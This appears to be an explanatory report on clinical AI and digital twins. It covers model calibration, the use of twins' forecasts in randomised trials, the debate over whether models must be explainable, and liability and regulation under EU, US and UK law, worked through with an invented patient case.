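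A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk develop the disease. Suppose a model gives two groups risks of 2% and 4%, but in a new country the true rates are 4% and 8%. It still ranks the groups correctly, but its estimates are half what they should be. The developers found that predicted and observed rates agreed well in the UK data. But UK Biobank participants were volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 69 when they joined and healthier than the general population, so a hospital elsewhere would have to check the rates again. Success in Denmark is little evidence that the model would work in populations that differ more from the UK's, because Denmark is also a wealthy northern European country with public health care.

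Delphi-2M receives diagnoses, sex and a few facts about lifestyle, but no record of treatments, so it cannot compare two drugs. It can support claims about who is likely to become ill, which might help a health service plan screening.

DT-GPT forecasts patients' measurements instead of diagnoses. Nikita Makarov and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on patients' records written out as text. They tested it on blood tests of people with lung cancer, vital signs in intensive care and memory scores of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Its average errors were 3.4%, 1.3% and 1.8% lower, respectively, than those of the best competing models. These gains are small. If the best competitor's forecasts of a memory score were off by 3.00 points on average, DT-GPT's would be off by about 2.95. The results suggest that a general language model can match specialised forecasting methods,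 but they don't show that doctors would notice the difference.

Few studies have tested anything more ambitious. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 publication records for learned models that simulate how a patient's condition changes, and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most work in the field uses old patient records, covers a single task or has not been tried on patients. Fan and colleagues warn that models that can generate realistic patient histories can also more easily generate histories that look plausible but are clinically wrong.

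### Twins as forecasts in clinical trials

A twin can be useful in a clinical trial even if its forecasts are mediocre. Before a trial begins, researchers use data from each participant to predict how that person would fare without the new treatment. They then randomise people as usual and use the forecasts to adjust for chance differences between the groups.

Let Y be a participant's outcome and M the twin's forecast. The adjusted estimate of the treatment's effect is

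(average Y in treated group − average Y in control group) − c × (average M in treated group − average M in control group),

where c is a number that the researchers estimate from the trial, reflecting how strongly outcomes follow the forecasts.

Suppose a trial tests a drug for memory loss. Over a year, the treated group loses 4.0 points on a memory test and the control group loses 5.0, so the drug seems to prevent 1.0 point of loss. But the twins had forecast losses of 5.6 for the treated group and 6.0 for the control group, because the people who got the drug happened to be slightly healthier. With c = 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the estimated benefit falls to 0.8 points.

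The twins in this example forecast a loss of 6.0 points for the control group, which lost only 5.0. This error does no harm, because the formula uses only the difference between the two groups' forecasts, and an error of one point in both groups cancels out. The trial assigns the drug at random, regardless of the forecasts, so the difference in M between the groups would average zero over many repetitions of the trial, however bad the twins are. Estimating c from the same trial adds a slight error, which becomes negligible in a large trial.

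The worse a twin's forecasts are, the less precision a trial gains by adjusting for them. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of r in both groups, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many participants as it would without adjustment. A trial that would have needed 400 people needs about 300 if the correlation is 0.5, 364 if it is 0.3, and all 400 if it is zero. Researchers who counted on 0.5 and got 0.3 would have too few participants and might miss a real benefit, but they would be no more likely than without adjustment to conclude that a useless drug works.

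The forecast must use only information from before randomisation, because later data could reflect the drug's effects. Researchers should also commit to the analysis in advance, so that they cannot try several twins and report the one with the most flattering result. Trials often adjust for simple measures such as age and the first memory score, so the gain from a twin should be measured against a trial that does this. A twin that mostly repeats this information will save few participants. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on PROCOVA, a version of the method from the company Unlearn.

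If twins replaced the control group instead, researchers would give everyone the drug and compare the results with the twins' forecasts. In the example, the treated group lost 4.0 points and the twins had forecast a loss of 5.6, so the drug would seem to save 1.6 points, twice the adjusted estimate. Without a second group, the twins' error could no longer cancel out. A drug that did nothing would appear to save about a point because the forecasts were too pessimistic.

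Enrolling more people would not help. With 10,000 participants, chance would hardly affect the result, but the twins' forecasts would still be about a point too pessimistic, so the researchers would report the wrong answer with great confidence. They also could not easily detect the error without the untreated participants they left out. Forecasts based on older records are especially likely to be wrong, because ordinary care improves and trial volunteers often do better than other patients. TWIN-VT has the same weakness, because it compared its results with a historical average success rate of 60%.

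A compromise is to keep a randomised control group but make it smaller, for example by giving the drug to two thirds of participants. More people then receive the new treatment, and the remaining controls still reveal any constant error in the forecasts. But subtracting a participant's forecast from their outcome does not give the drug's effect on that person, because the difference also includes the twin's error.

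## Is an explanation needed if the model has been well tested?

A hospital can have good evidence that a model works without anyone knowing how it reaches its answers. Researchers disagree about whether doctors should rely on such a model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question from a six-year period and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

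### The argument from drugs

The philosopher Alex London made the best-known case against requiring explanations in 2019. It rests on two premises:

1. Doctors may prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody understands if careful trials show that it works.
2. Researchers can test a model just as carefully without understanding how it works.

If both premises are true, doctors may also use a well-tested model that nobody can explain. Medical history supports the first premise. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) recounts that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

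London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar case, in which drugs meant to prevent abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths from those rhythms.

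A further argument concerns accuracy. If M is the set of all possible models for a task and E is the set of those that people can understand, then E is part of M, so

best performance in E ≤ best performance in M.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that requiring explanations can never improve the best achievable performance and may reduce it. This is correct, but the reduction may be zero, and their conclusion compares the best possible models, not the ones a team will actually find. For records of meaningful measurements, Rudin's evidence suggests that the loss is often small.

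*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* accepts the argument from drugs only to the extent that medical outcomes are all that matters. People may also want to know the reasons for a decision about them, and a calculation that nobody can follow or evaluate arguably does not provide any.

### Objections to the explanations themselves

Other critics accept that a good explanation would be valuable but doubt that current methods provide one. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object to post-hoc explanations but not to interpretable models. Like Rudin, they point out that such explanations only approximate the model, so the reasons given may not be the real ones. This leaves doctors with what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Someone investigating a mistake could also look for its cause in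 the wrong place.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish explanation from justification. Even a perfect account of how a model reached a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis is right, so they prefer thorough validation. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* similarly proposes that if nobody can explain a tool, it should be judged by whether its use is justified.

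*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) replies that critics hold software to a higher standard than they hold people. The reasons a consultant gives for a judgement often differ from the thinking behind it, yet colleagues find them useful. Post-hoc explanations can likewise help users predict how a model's output will change, and in one study they made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate. Other experiments have found no benefit, and Digital Health Insights (2026) reports one in which explanations sometimes did harm.

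The reply also includes an example that shows why faithfulness still matters. A manager rejects a technical upgrade, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money is a good reason, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Suppose an explanation attributes a cancer warning to the size of a lump when the network actually responded to the type of scanner. The explanation might usefully prompt a doctor to measure the lump again, but a smaller measurement would not change the warning, so the doctor could not use the explanation to work out when the advice would be different.

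### What doctors need to justify, check and dispute

Supporters of explanations argue that patients can't properly consent to treatment unless their doctor can say why it is right for them. Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent has never required an account of mechanisms, only of risks and benefits. They cite estimates that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, and doctors still treat them with their consent.

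They also argue that a doctor who has other evidence for a treatment can use it to explain the decision, while a doctor who has none could not judge the model's explanation anyway. They overlook cases where the explanation points to evidence that the doctor has but missed, like the patient's report of a phobia in the mental health study described earlier.

Patients may instead need to know how the model's developer defined a good outcome. For example, a model might recommend surgery because it gives the best chance of surviving five years, while the patient cares more about avoiding a particular side effect. The developer can state this definition without explaining the network's calculations. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability do not accommodate patients' interests.

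Doctors also have to recognise patients whom the tests did not cover. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen rejects the comparison of AI with lithium, a drug for mood disorders whose mechanism remains uncertain, because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into the decision. The doctor can hold back if the patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can equally compare a patient with the people in a model's training data. That works for characteristics the developer recorded and published, but not for a feature that nobody thought to list, such as an unusual implant that confuses an image classifier. A heat map centred on the implant might alert the doctor, although a normal-looking map would not show that the prediction was safe.

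Third, doctors need explanations so that they can dispute a model's mistakes. If a model contradicts a doctor's diagnosis and gives no reason, the doctor has no reasoning to challenge. Blackman and Veerapen compare such a model to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a guideline panel can publish its reasons and answer questions about them. A doctor can therefore learn that a recommendation assumes healthy kidneys, and not follow it for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

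For some decisions, even critics of explanations want a model that people can read. Babic and colleagues imagine software that uses predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients who lose out have a claim to know the rules in advance, so the paper recommends an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate.

### Advising a doctor and replacing one

Blackman and Veerapen's main complaint is that many arguments for explanations depend on confusing the use of an unexplained model with letting it decide automatically, or on assuming that a doctor who uses a model uses nothing else. A patient could not challenge the reasoning of a black box that alone decided who received dialysis. But if a doctor decides after considering the model's output, the patient can ask the doctor for reasons and appeal against them. They conclude that the published arguments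 make a strong case against autonomous black boxes but do not show that doctors need explanations from a model that only advises them.

The distinction is sound, but it assumes that doctors weigh the advice. Experiments have shown that clinicians often follow wrong advice, so a model meant only to advise may in practice determine the decision. This weakens Blackman and Veerapen's conclusion but does not establish the opposite, because explanations have not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong advice. Requiring doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's output might do more than explanations to ensure that they make the decision themselves.

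### Finding faults before patients are harmed

There is much less disagreement about whether explanations are useful to engineers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Babic and colleagues also accept that explanations can help researchers generate testable ideas.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine*, describe a model that seemed to pass its tests easily. In 2020, researchers reported that it could detect cancer from traces of microbial DNA in tissue samples with 95% to 100% accuracy. Three years later, another team showed that the result was invalid, partly because databases had labelled human DNA as microbial. One warning sign was that the model relied on some microbes that nobody had found in humans, including species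 from extreme environments. To notice this, the critics had to know which microbes the model was using, since high accuracy on the original data would not have revealed the problem.

London and his critics disagree about the pneumonia model described earlier, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. London argues that this prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. Ratti and Zuchowski agree that clear documentation of the data and the intended use could have exposed the mismatch between the two. However, someone has to suspect that treatment has distorted the data before they can document the distortion. The researchers who found the problem could see the asthma term in their model.

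Ratti and Zuchowski give explanations a limited role that fits both cases. An explanation can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, but it cannot provide evidence that the model works.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison works fairly well for an image classifier, because developers can freeze one version and researchers can randomly assign patients to doctors who do or do not use it. There are still two important differences.

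Unlike a drug, a classifier helps only if someone responds to it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Hildt, 2025) describes a model that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who didn't. Hildt suggests that the lack of any explanation may have made them reluctant to trust the alerts, but notes that poor training or the many false alarms could also be responsible. Nobody has tested which it was. The trial does show that testing a model well includes testing it with the people who will use it.

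Classifiers also depend more on their surroundings than drugs do. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model that outperformed eye specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to combine its judgement with a clinician's. But drugs need the right conditions too. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that trials establish the dose and timing at which a drug works, and the kind of patient it works for. Developers could define the conditions for a model in the same way.

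The second premise describes something researchers can do but usually have not done. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a prescription drug that doctors trust because they know the FDA has examined the trials. But they report that, as of 2021, most AI-based devices had reached the US market by a route that requires similarity to an existing device but usually not a clinical trial. London's argument applies only to models that have passed careful tests, so it gives doctors no reason to accept a device like that without an explanation.

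Digital twins fit the comparison less well because every patient has a different twin, which may change each week. Researchers can partly solve this by treating the procedure for building and updating the twins as the product and keeping it fixed during a trial. The diabetes trials described earlier tested whole programmes in roughly this way. But such a trial cannot test a twin's prediction of how one patient would respond to a treatment they haven't tried.

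Suppose 50% of patients recover with usual care, and a trial compares this with treatment guided by a digital twin. Following the twin raises the chance of recovery to 60% for 80% of patients but lowers it to 40% for the other 20%. The recovery rate with the twin is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, so the trial correctly shows that using the twin is better overall. Yet one patient in five has a better chance of recovery with usual care, and may still see a confident message that the twin's recommendation is better for them.

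A drug can also help most patients and harm some. A drug's trial supports a claim about the average patient, and doctors usually present it that way. But a twin may predict that treatment A will lower one patient's risk by 10 points more than treatment B, and the trial did not test that prediction.

### More explanation or narrower claims?

One response is that explanations are more necessary for digital twins than for classifiers. If no outcome can show whether a twin's comparison is right, a doctor can check only the reasoning behind it. Engineers accept calculations for a bridge that hasn't been built because they understand the physics and can inspect the assumptions. Similarly, if a doctor learned that one of the two blood-pressure twins described earlier assumed a blood flow of 5, the doctor could check that assumption by measuring the patient's flow.

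This argument supports explanations that show the doctor which values came from the patient, which the developers assumed, and whether any comparable patients have had the treatment. A chart of how much each input contributed to the output would not provide this information. A twin that consists of one large neural network may be unable to provide it at all, so the argument also favours mechanistic models whose assumptions a doctor can question.

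The opposing response is that the twin should report only what the evidence supports, such as "in a trial, people with your condition who followed this system's advice did better on average". By London's reasoning, that statement needs no more explanation than aspirin does. Surgeons who removed too much breast tissue had a clear theory but no trial to support it. A doctor who accepts a twin's untested comparison because its equations make sense is in much the same position, since nobody understands the body as well as engineers understand a bridge. A good explanation could make the comparison more persuasive without making it more likely to be true.

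Narrower claims have a drawback, because many patients have combinations of illnesses that no trial has covered, and their doctors still have to choose a treatment. If the twin gives no comparison of treatments, the doctor must reason about the patient's biology unaided, with no better evidence. A twin with stated assumptions could help with that reasoning, provided that the doctor treats its output as a hypothesis and watches for early signs that it is wrong.

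Narrowing the claim made for a twin is still a more basic requirement than explaining the twin, because even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot replace a missing outcome. But a developer who wants a twin to go beyond what trials support has a stronger duty to explain it than the maker of a well-tested classifier, because the doctor has little else to check.

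## Who answers for a wrong recommendation, and what explanation does the law require?

A patient harmed after a doctor follows a digital twin's advice may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital, the twin's developer or a company that supplied its data. The doctor is the easiest to identify and blame. Laws in Europe and the United States mostly require human oversight and documentation of the model. A few entitle patients to an explanation of an individual decision, but these laws seldom cover treatment advice.

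### One injury and four possible defendants

Peter, an invented patient, has low blood pressure. His digital twin is twin A from earlier, which matches his pressure by assuming a blood flow of 5, and it recommends a vasopressor. His flow is really 4, so fluids would have raised his pressure more. Doctors at this hospital normally give fluids first, but Peter's doctor follows the twin. The drug narrows Peter's blood vessels, and he loses two fingers to poor circulation.

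To win a negligence claim, Peter must generally prove that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard and injured him as a result. Each possible defendant could have known something different.

**The doctor** could have measured Peter's flow, and had a reason to do so if the screen marked the 5 as an assumption. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) explains that a doctor's liability under US law depends mainly on whether they gave the standard care. If competent doctors would have given fluids, the twin's recommendation is a weak defence. If many would have chosen the drug, the doctor would probably not be liable, even though the advice was wrong for Peter.

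**The hospital** chose the twin, trained the staff and could have tracked the twin's errors. It often has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it may also be negligent itself, for example if it used the twin on patients whom the validation study had excluded.

**The developer** knew that the software filled in a flow of 5 when nobody had measured it. Peter could argue that the company should have displayed a warning. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a claimant may have to show that a safer design was feasible. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) review US court decisions on injuries involving software. They expect opaque models to make this proof harder, because the claimant has to identify what was wrong with the design.

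**The data supplier** provided the records from which the developer derived the default flow, and might have known that they included few patients like Peter. But to hold the supplier liable, Peter would have to show that the records led to his injury through the developer's model and the doctor's decision. The developer is in a better position to sue the supplier because the two have a contract.

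An explanation could help Peter prove carelessness by revealing the assumed flow. It would not prove that the drug caused his injury, because that depends on what would have happened if he had been given fluids.

Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not. Suppose trials show that 30% of patients like Peter suffer this kind of injury when they get the drug first, and 20% when they get fluids first. Out of every 30 patients injured after the drug, fluids would have spared at least ten. The chance that the drug caused Peter's injury is therefore at least

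(30 − 20) / 30 = 33%.

The chance could be higher if fluids would also have injured some patients whom the drug spared, but the trials can't show that. If the rate with fluids were 10%, the chance would be at least 67%, which is enough. This is why some courts look for evidence that the risk at least doubled. Peter could also ask the twin to simulate his recovery with fluids, but the defendants could fairly object that nobody can check the result.

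### When the doctor overrides correct advice

Now suppose the twin has a measured flow of 4 and correctly recommends fluids, but the doctor gives the drug instead. The developer has done nothing wrong. The doctor can defend the decision if the drug was an accepted choice, because rejecting a computer's advice is not negligent in itself.

But the hospital's records will show that the doctor rejected the advice, and Peter's lawyer can ask why. A note such as "fluid on the lungs, more fluid unsafe" would be a good answer. If most hospitals come to rely on such twins, consulting one may become part of standard care, and ignoring it without a reason would be harder to defend. The hospital might share the blame if it knew that its staff had learned to dismiss the twin's advice because of frequent false alarms.

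### How jurors and the public assign blame

Experiments suggest that jurors may judge doctors somewhat differently than the law does. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. In each, an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

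Participants judged doctors who accepted the AI's recommendation of standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation of non-standard care and gave standard care instead got no similar benefit. A jury might therefore blame a doctor in Peter's first case less than the legal rule implies, and might give less credit to one who rejected the twin's unusual advice.

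In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge legal liability when an AI system is right and the doctor is wrong. They asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

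| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

An AI system that missed the same problem gave the radiologist little protection compared with using no AI, and the differences could easily be due to chance. When the AI found the problem the radiologist had missed, the share siding with the patient was 23 percentage points higher for the bleed and 15 points higher for the cancer than when the AI missed it too. A radiologist who knew this might accept doubtful AI findings to avoid liability, which would lead to unnecessary tests.

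Participants were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI made errors, although the effect was clear only for the brain bleed. A model's documented error rate can therefore matter in court as well as in patient care, because a radiologist who dismissed a warning looks less careless if most of the system's warnings are false.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and decided alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, which could weaken these effects. The experiments also concerned single recommendations and image readings, not digital twins.

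*Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Khullar et al., 2021) reports a survey of 1,007 members of the US public and 192 physicians. Most people in both groups (66% of the public and 57% of physicians) thought that doctors should be liable for errors in care that involved AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the company that sold the system responsible (44% against 33%).

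### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) argue in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks". A clinician who has to approve an AI system's output may absorb liability for decisions that developers and managers made earlier and that the clinician could not control.

The argument draws on a British study in which clinicians held simulated consultations with actors playing patients. The decision was either whether to move someone with diabetes to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. Each clinician held three consultations, using three of six versions of a mock AI tool, which ranged from presenting information to recommending a treatment. The clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians who expect to be held liable may switch the tools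 off.

The study shows what people expect, not how courts divide responsibility. An employer or insurer often pays the damages, but the doctor may still face a disciplinary inquiry and a damaged reputation. Contracts can also shift the cost, for example if a hospital agrees not to hold the software company responsible. The concern is still reasonable, because clinicians in experiments often failed to notice wrong advice even when they had explanations. Requiring their approval may therefore make them responsible without giving them much control.

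### What the main rules demand

The table shows how the main rules would apply to a twin that advises a doctor on treatment.

| Rule | What it demands | Does it cover the twin? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Documentation for the hospital | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of one decision | Usually not |
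| EU data-protection law | Explanation of one automated decision | Only if the doctor has no real part in the decision |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence in court | Yes, if sold after 9 December 2026 |
| US test for exempt software | Enough information to review a recommendation | Seldom, because most twins analyse images or signals |
| US health-record rule | Documentation of the model | Only if the record system's developer supplies it |

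### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is used in a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs approval from an outside body (Annex I), or if it has a listed sensitive use, such as deciding who is eligible for public services (Annex III). A twin that recommends treatment would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device.

Article 13 of the Act, in the version published by the European Commission, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, so those for Peter's twin should warn that the advice may be wrong if nobody has measured the patient's flow. The instructions must also describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output, but only "where applicable".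 Developers must therefore document the model, but Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation of each recommendation.

Article 14 requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. A doctor who was aware of that risk could still have no way to tell that Peter's recommendation was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too heavily on developers and does not adequately address how a system's design and surroundings cause the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware.

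Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internal calculations.

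The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a twin that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Peter therefore could not use Article 86 to find out why the twin recommended the drug. He might have this right if a public health service had used AI to decide whether he was eligible for treatment.

The European Commission's examples of health uses on the list include ranking patients in an emergency department and allocating limited hours of home care. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not on the list, as long as nobody uses its output to restrict or prioritise access. Some products fall under both routes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that an emergency triage tool that is also a medical device would have to meet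 both sets of conditions.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Telling a patient who was refused home care that "an AI system assessed your application" would not meet that standard. The patient would need to know, for example, that the system had recorded them as living with a relative who could help.

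### Later dates and a possible exemption for devices

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards and national authorities needed to enforce them were not ready. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products in Annex I. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

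Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this applies to digital twins. Entering a new blood pressure reading hardly changes a twin's design, replacing its equations with a neural network probably does, and weekly retraining falls somewhere in between.

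The duties may also be reduced before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and it may limit overlapping duties there, including those in Articles 13 and 14. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by removing medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applied specific ones to them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

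That proposal is still under discussion. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI-based devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

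### The data-protection ruling in case C-203/22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

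The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The company must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

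In Peter's case, such an explanation could be "with a flow of 4, the twin would have recommended fluids", which would reveal the assumption that mattered.

However, Peter probably has no right to it. The rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, but a doctor decided his treatment. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Peter could argue that the same is true if doctors accept nearly everything a twin recommends, but it is unsettled whether a court would extend that reasoning to medical advice.

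AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that Article 86 of the AI Act adds nothing where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation. The right in Article 86 may matter more when a person makes the final decision, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

### How the new Product Liability Directive eases proof

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a patient can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Peter would have to prove that the twin was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive does not cover the doctor's own negligence, which national law still governs.

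A wrong recommendation does not prove that the twin was defective, just as a side effect does not prove that a drug is defective. The twin is defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, taking into account its instructions and any ability to keep learning. Peter's best argument would be that the twin presented an assumed flow as a measured one.

The directive helps claimants in several steps:

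1. If Peter presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the version of the twin and the values it used. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the twin was defective. It must do the same if the twin broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
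3. If Peter still faces excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The third step therefore shifts part of the burden of an opaque system to the manufacturer. But Peter must still show that his version of events is likely, and the figures of 30% and 20% might not be enough.

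Once the AI Act's duties apply, missing instructions or oversight features could also help a patient prove a defect, if those duties were meant to prevent the injury the patient suffered.

The directive also partly addresses the concern about liability sinks. If a defective twin and a careless doctor both contributed to Peter's injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes him. A company that supplied a defective component can be liable as well. A continuous data feed that the twin depends on may count as a component. But information as such is not a product, so a claim against the supplier of old training records would be harder.

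### The US test for exempt software

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as continuous glucose readings. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

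For the last condition, the FDA recommends disclosing the inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. This software doesn't meet the condition because doctors can't see exactly which inputs it uses, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

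The test therefore calls for documentation of the model and some explanation of each output, but only as a condition of the exemption. Software that fails the test is a medical device, which a company can still sell if it meets the FDA's device requirements. The guidance is not binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

Better explanations would not exempt most digital twins from regulation as devices. The FDA's list of devices includes software that calculates coronary blood flow from CT scans and software that recommends treatment from a file of genetic variants. A program that patients use to calculate insulin doses is also a device, because its users are not health professionals. Peter's twin would not be exempt either, because the FDA thinks doctors making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from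 FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical".

The exemption may also increase doctors' exposure to liability. If software shows the basis for a wrong recommendation and a doctor follows it, the company can argue that the doctor had everything needed to spot the mistake.

### US rules for health-record software

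A separate federal rule, HTI-1, applies to companies whose electronic health-record systems are government-certified. Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with these systems have had to let users see 31 kinds of information about each tool, including its purpose, inputs, training data, known risks, performance in outside tests and schedule for updates. A hospital could use this to check whether a sepsis model had been tested on patients like its own.

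This documentation describes the model and would not show why a particular patient received a high score. The rule also does not require health-record companies to produce the same information for every tool that a hospital buys elsewhere or builds itself.

In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals that want the information would be safer requiring it in their contracts than relying on the rule to remain in place.

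### The United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act and new liability directive do not apply in Great Britain. Peter could sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, and the court would ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported the treatment and whether that opinion was logical. He could also sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under that law.

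The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement and to let them contest those decisions. As in the EU, this would seldom cover a treatment that a doctor chose. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, published further guidance in July 2026 on when AI products count as medical devices, along with findings from its AI Airlock testing programme.
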